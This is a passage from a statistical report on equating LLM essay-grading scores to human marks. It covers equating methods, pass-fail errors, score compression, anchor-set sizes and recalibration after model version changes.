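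The mean offset removed most of the error that any conversion could remove, and with 100 anchors the study found no reliable difference between it and the method reported as linear equating. Sunkavalli attributes the poor equipercentile result to overfitting, but the error formulas suggest that it comes from keeping the spread of the human marks. Those marks had a standard deviation of about 180, and the models' correlations with them averaged .515. With those values, any conversion that gives a model's marks the same spread as the human marks, as equipercentile equating does, should have an error of about 177, however many anchors there are. Regression should have an error of about 154. The error of 154 reported for linear equating is too low for that method and matches regression almost exactly, so the procedure was probably a regression. This comparison is therefore not a good reason to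 reject equipercentile equating if a team needs converted marks with a realistic spread.

Conversion helped more with pass-or-fail decisions, but it left many errors. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human marks but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite. A mean offset cut these false failures to 10% but raised false passes from 1% to 16%, so 26% of essays were still misclassified. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the 12 models was fit to make such decisions alone. Uncorrected models also did badly on one of the English sets, where a trained rater supplied the standard. The median model wrongly failed 66% of all essays in that set, compared with 4% for the other trained rater, so the uncertain human reference isn't the whole explanation.

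Errors of this kind remain even after a perfect conversion. If two graders' marks are normally distributed with the same mean and spread, the share of essays that fall on opposite sides of the mean is

arccos(ρ)/π

This is exactly one third when the correlation is .5, and still 14% when it is .9. Reducing it requires a grader that agrees better with H about which essays are good.

### Score compression and regression to the mean

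Models often seem to avoid the ends of the scale, marking weak essays too high and strong ones too low. In Sunkavalli's Portuguese data, the models scored the weakest fifth of essays an average of 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth an average of 216 points below.

Sorting essays by the human mark can create this pattern by itself. Some of the essays with the highest human marks were marked too generously, and another grader will tend to mark those lower. Suppose linear equating has given H's and A's marks the same mean and spread. Essays that H marks at 780 average 690 from A, and essays that H marks at 420 average 510. A's marks look compressed, but sorting the essays by A's marks instead would make H's look equally compressed.

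*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) grouped answers by a language model's bias score, from 1 to 5, rather than by the human ratings, and averaged the ratings of 47 people in each group. The people's averages were higher than the model's score at the low end and slightly lower at the high end. Staab and colleagues describe the human ratings as more compressed, and suggest this is partly because people read summaries instead of the full answers. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern even if people used the whole scale.

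With two human marks per essay, researchers can tell real compression from this artefact. Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one rater's marks and compared the models with the other rater, whose errors had not influenced the sorting. In two of the four sets, all 11 models still became stricter relative to the second rater as quality rose. A third set showed no compression, and the fourth, a set of long narratives, showed the reverse pattern. Compression is therefore real for some essay tasks, but the Portuguese figures probably exaggerate it. Where it is real, a single offset will leave weak writers' marks too high and strong writers' marks too low, so the conversion needs to stretch the scale as well as shift it.

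### The same ranking with a larger gap

Differences in spread also matter when a study measures the size of an improvement. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) studied code that software had reconstructed from compiled programs and a language model had then rewritten to be easier to read. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the usefulness of the code from 1 to 5 before and after rewriting. One person who did not know the study's hypotheses rated the same 20 pairs.

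| Grader | Before rewriting | After rewriting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.30 | 4.75 | 3.45 |

The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was .77, and both graders nearly always preferred the rewritten code. But the gap between the model's ratings of the two versions was 2.8 times as large as the human's, mainly because the model rated the original code much lower. Adding a constant to the model's ratings would leave its gap at 3.45. Multiplying them by .36 would reduce the gap to 1.25.

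Twenty pairs and one human rater are too few to justify using that multiplier elsewhere. The rater had no experience of reverse engineering, and when they rated four pairs a second time, the new ratings differed from the old ones by almost a point on average. Asjad therefore doesn't claim that the model was wrong. The difference in gaps was consistent, however, appearing in 17 of the 20 pairs and on all four questions that the graders answered. Reporting only the model's ratings would have given a much larger estimate of the benefit than reporting only the person's.

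### How many anchor items a team needs

The size of the anchor set depends on what the team will do with the converted marks. A mean offset is an average of differences between two graders, so its standard error is

s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of anchor essays. For H and A, s is 159, and the standard error is 50 points with 10 anchors, 29 with 30 and 16 with 100.

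These errors hardly matter for individual essays, because the graders' ordinary disagreement is much larger. The total error for one essay is s√(1 + 1/n), which comes to 167 points with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Sunkavalli found the same three values on the Portuguese essays. Using more than about 30 anchors therefore barely improves the scores of individual essays.

Estimating an average takes many more anchors, because an error in the offset shifts every converted score in the same direction and doesn't cancel out. If A marks 10,000 essays and the team wants to estimate H's average to within 10 points with 95% confidence, the team needs almost 1,000 anchors. With 100 anchors, the margin of error is 31 points.

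Linear equating also has to estimate two standard deviations, and errors in these matter most far from the mean. For a mark z standard deviations from A's average, the standard error with normally distributed marks is approximately

σ_H √{(1 − ρ)[2 + (1 + ρ)z²]/n}

With 100 anchors, this is 18 points at A's average and 36 points two standard deviations away. Equipercentile equating needs even more data at the extremes, since only two or three essays in 100 will be more than two standard deviations above the mean. Smoothing the distributions first reduces the random error but adds some bias.

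Moses gives a long-standing rule that an anchor test should have at least 20 questions or 20% of the length of the full test. Essays in an anchor set correspond to test takers rather than questions, so the relevant advice is Moses's recommendation to work out the sample size from the standard error.

The anchors should also resemble the essays whose scores the team will convert. According to Moses, some of the most serious errors in linking tests have come from estimating a conversion on one group and applying it to another. Choosing only excellent and terrible essays as anchors would raise the correlation between H and A, and a regression fitted to them would then shrink the scores of ordinary essays too little. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how strongly the spread of quality can affect such statistics. In simulations where a judge always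 got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong, a standard reliability coefficient rose from .01 to .68 as the answers varied more in quality.

If there are enough anchors, the team can fit the conversion separately to different kinds of essay, such as those by students and those by AI systems. If the fitted conversions differ greatly, a single conversion will be unfair to some writers. The team also needs to score the anchors the same way as the other essays. If 30% of the variance in A's marks is noise that changes from call to call, the standard deviation of ten-call averages is only 85% of that of single calls. A linear conversion fitted to single calls would then give those averages a standard deviation of about 154 instead of 180.

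### When to repeat the conversion

A new version of a model is in effect a new grader. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of models from the same provider on the Portuguese essays. A positive shift means the newer model was more lenient.

| Change of model | Shift in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
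| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and their direction varied even within one model family. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 without a new conversion would have seen its students' average score fall by 133 points, or 0.74 of a human standard deviation, with no change in their writing. Refitting the offset on 100 anchor essays removed this false decline to within about 13 points in 95% of simulated cases. Sunkavalli ran every model through one company's platform, so part of each shift may have come from how the platform ran them.

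The audit had predicted that severity would change while agreement with human marks stayed the same. That was wrong, since weighted kappa clearly changed in four of the five comparisons. Watching severity directly is still more efficient, because it also shows the direction and size of the change. The team can have both versions mark the same anchor essays and test whether the average difference is zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of Δ points in a test at the 5% level, it needs about

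8(s/Δ)²

essays, where s is now the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions' marks. This was between 47 and 104 points in the audit, much less than the disagreement between models and people. With s at 70, detecting a shift of 30 points takes about 44 essays. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point shift needed about 100.

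A conversion must also be redone when the rubric changes. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall mark instead of five separate ones, some models' severity shifted by up to 0.79 of a human standard deviation. Changing the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 0 moved average marks by at most 9 points. New human reviewers can also make a conversion out of date, because the scale it was meant to reproduce may have changed.

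A team should convert each new version's scores directly to the human markers' scale. Converting them through a chain of earlier versions lets random errors build up. Testing programmes limit this by linking a new form to several old ones, and Moses reports that the SAT used four from 1994 to 2016. A team should also have each version mark the whole anchor set while that version is still available. During Sunkavalli's study, the platform withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 before it had marked the English essays.
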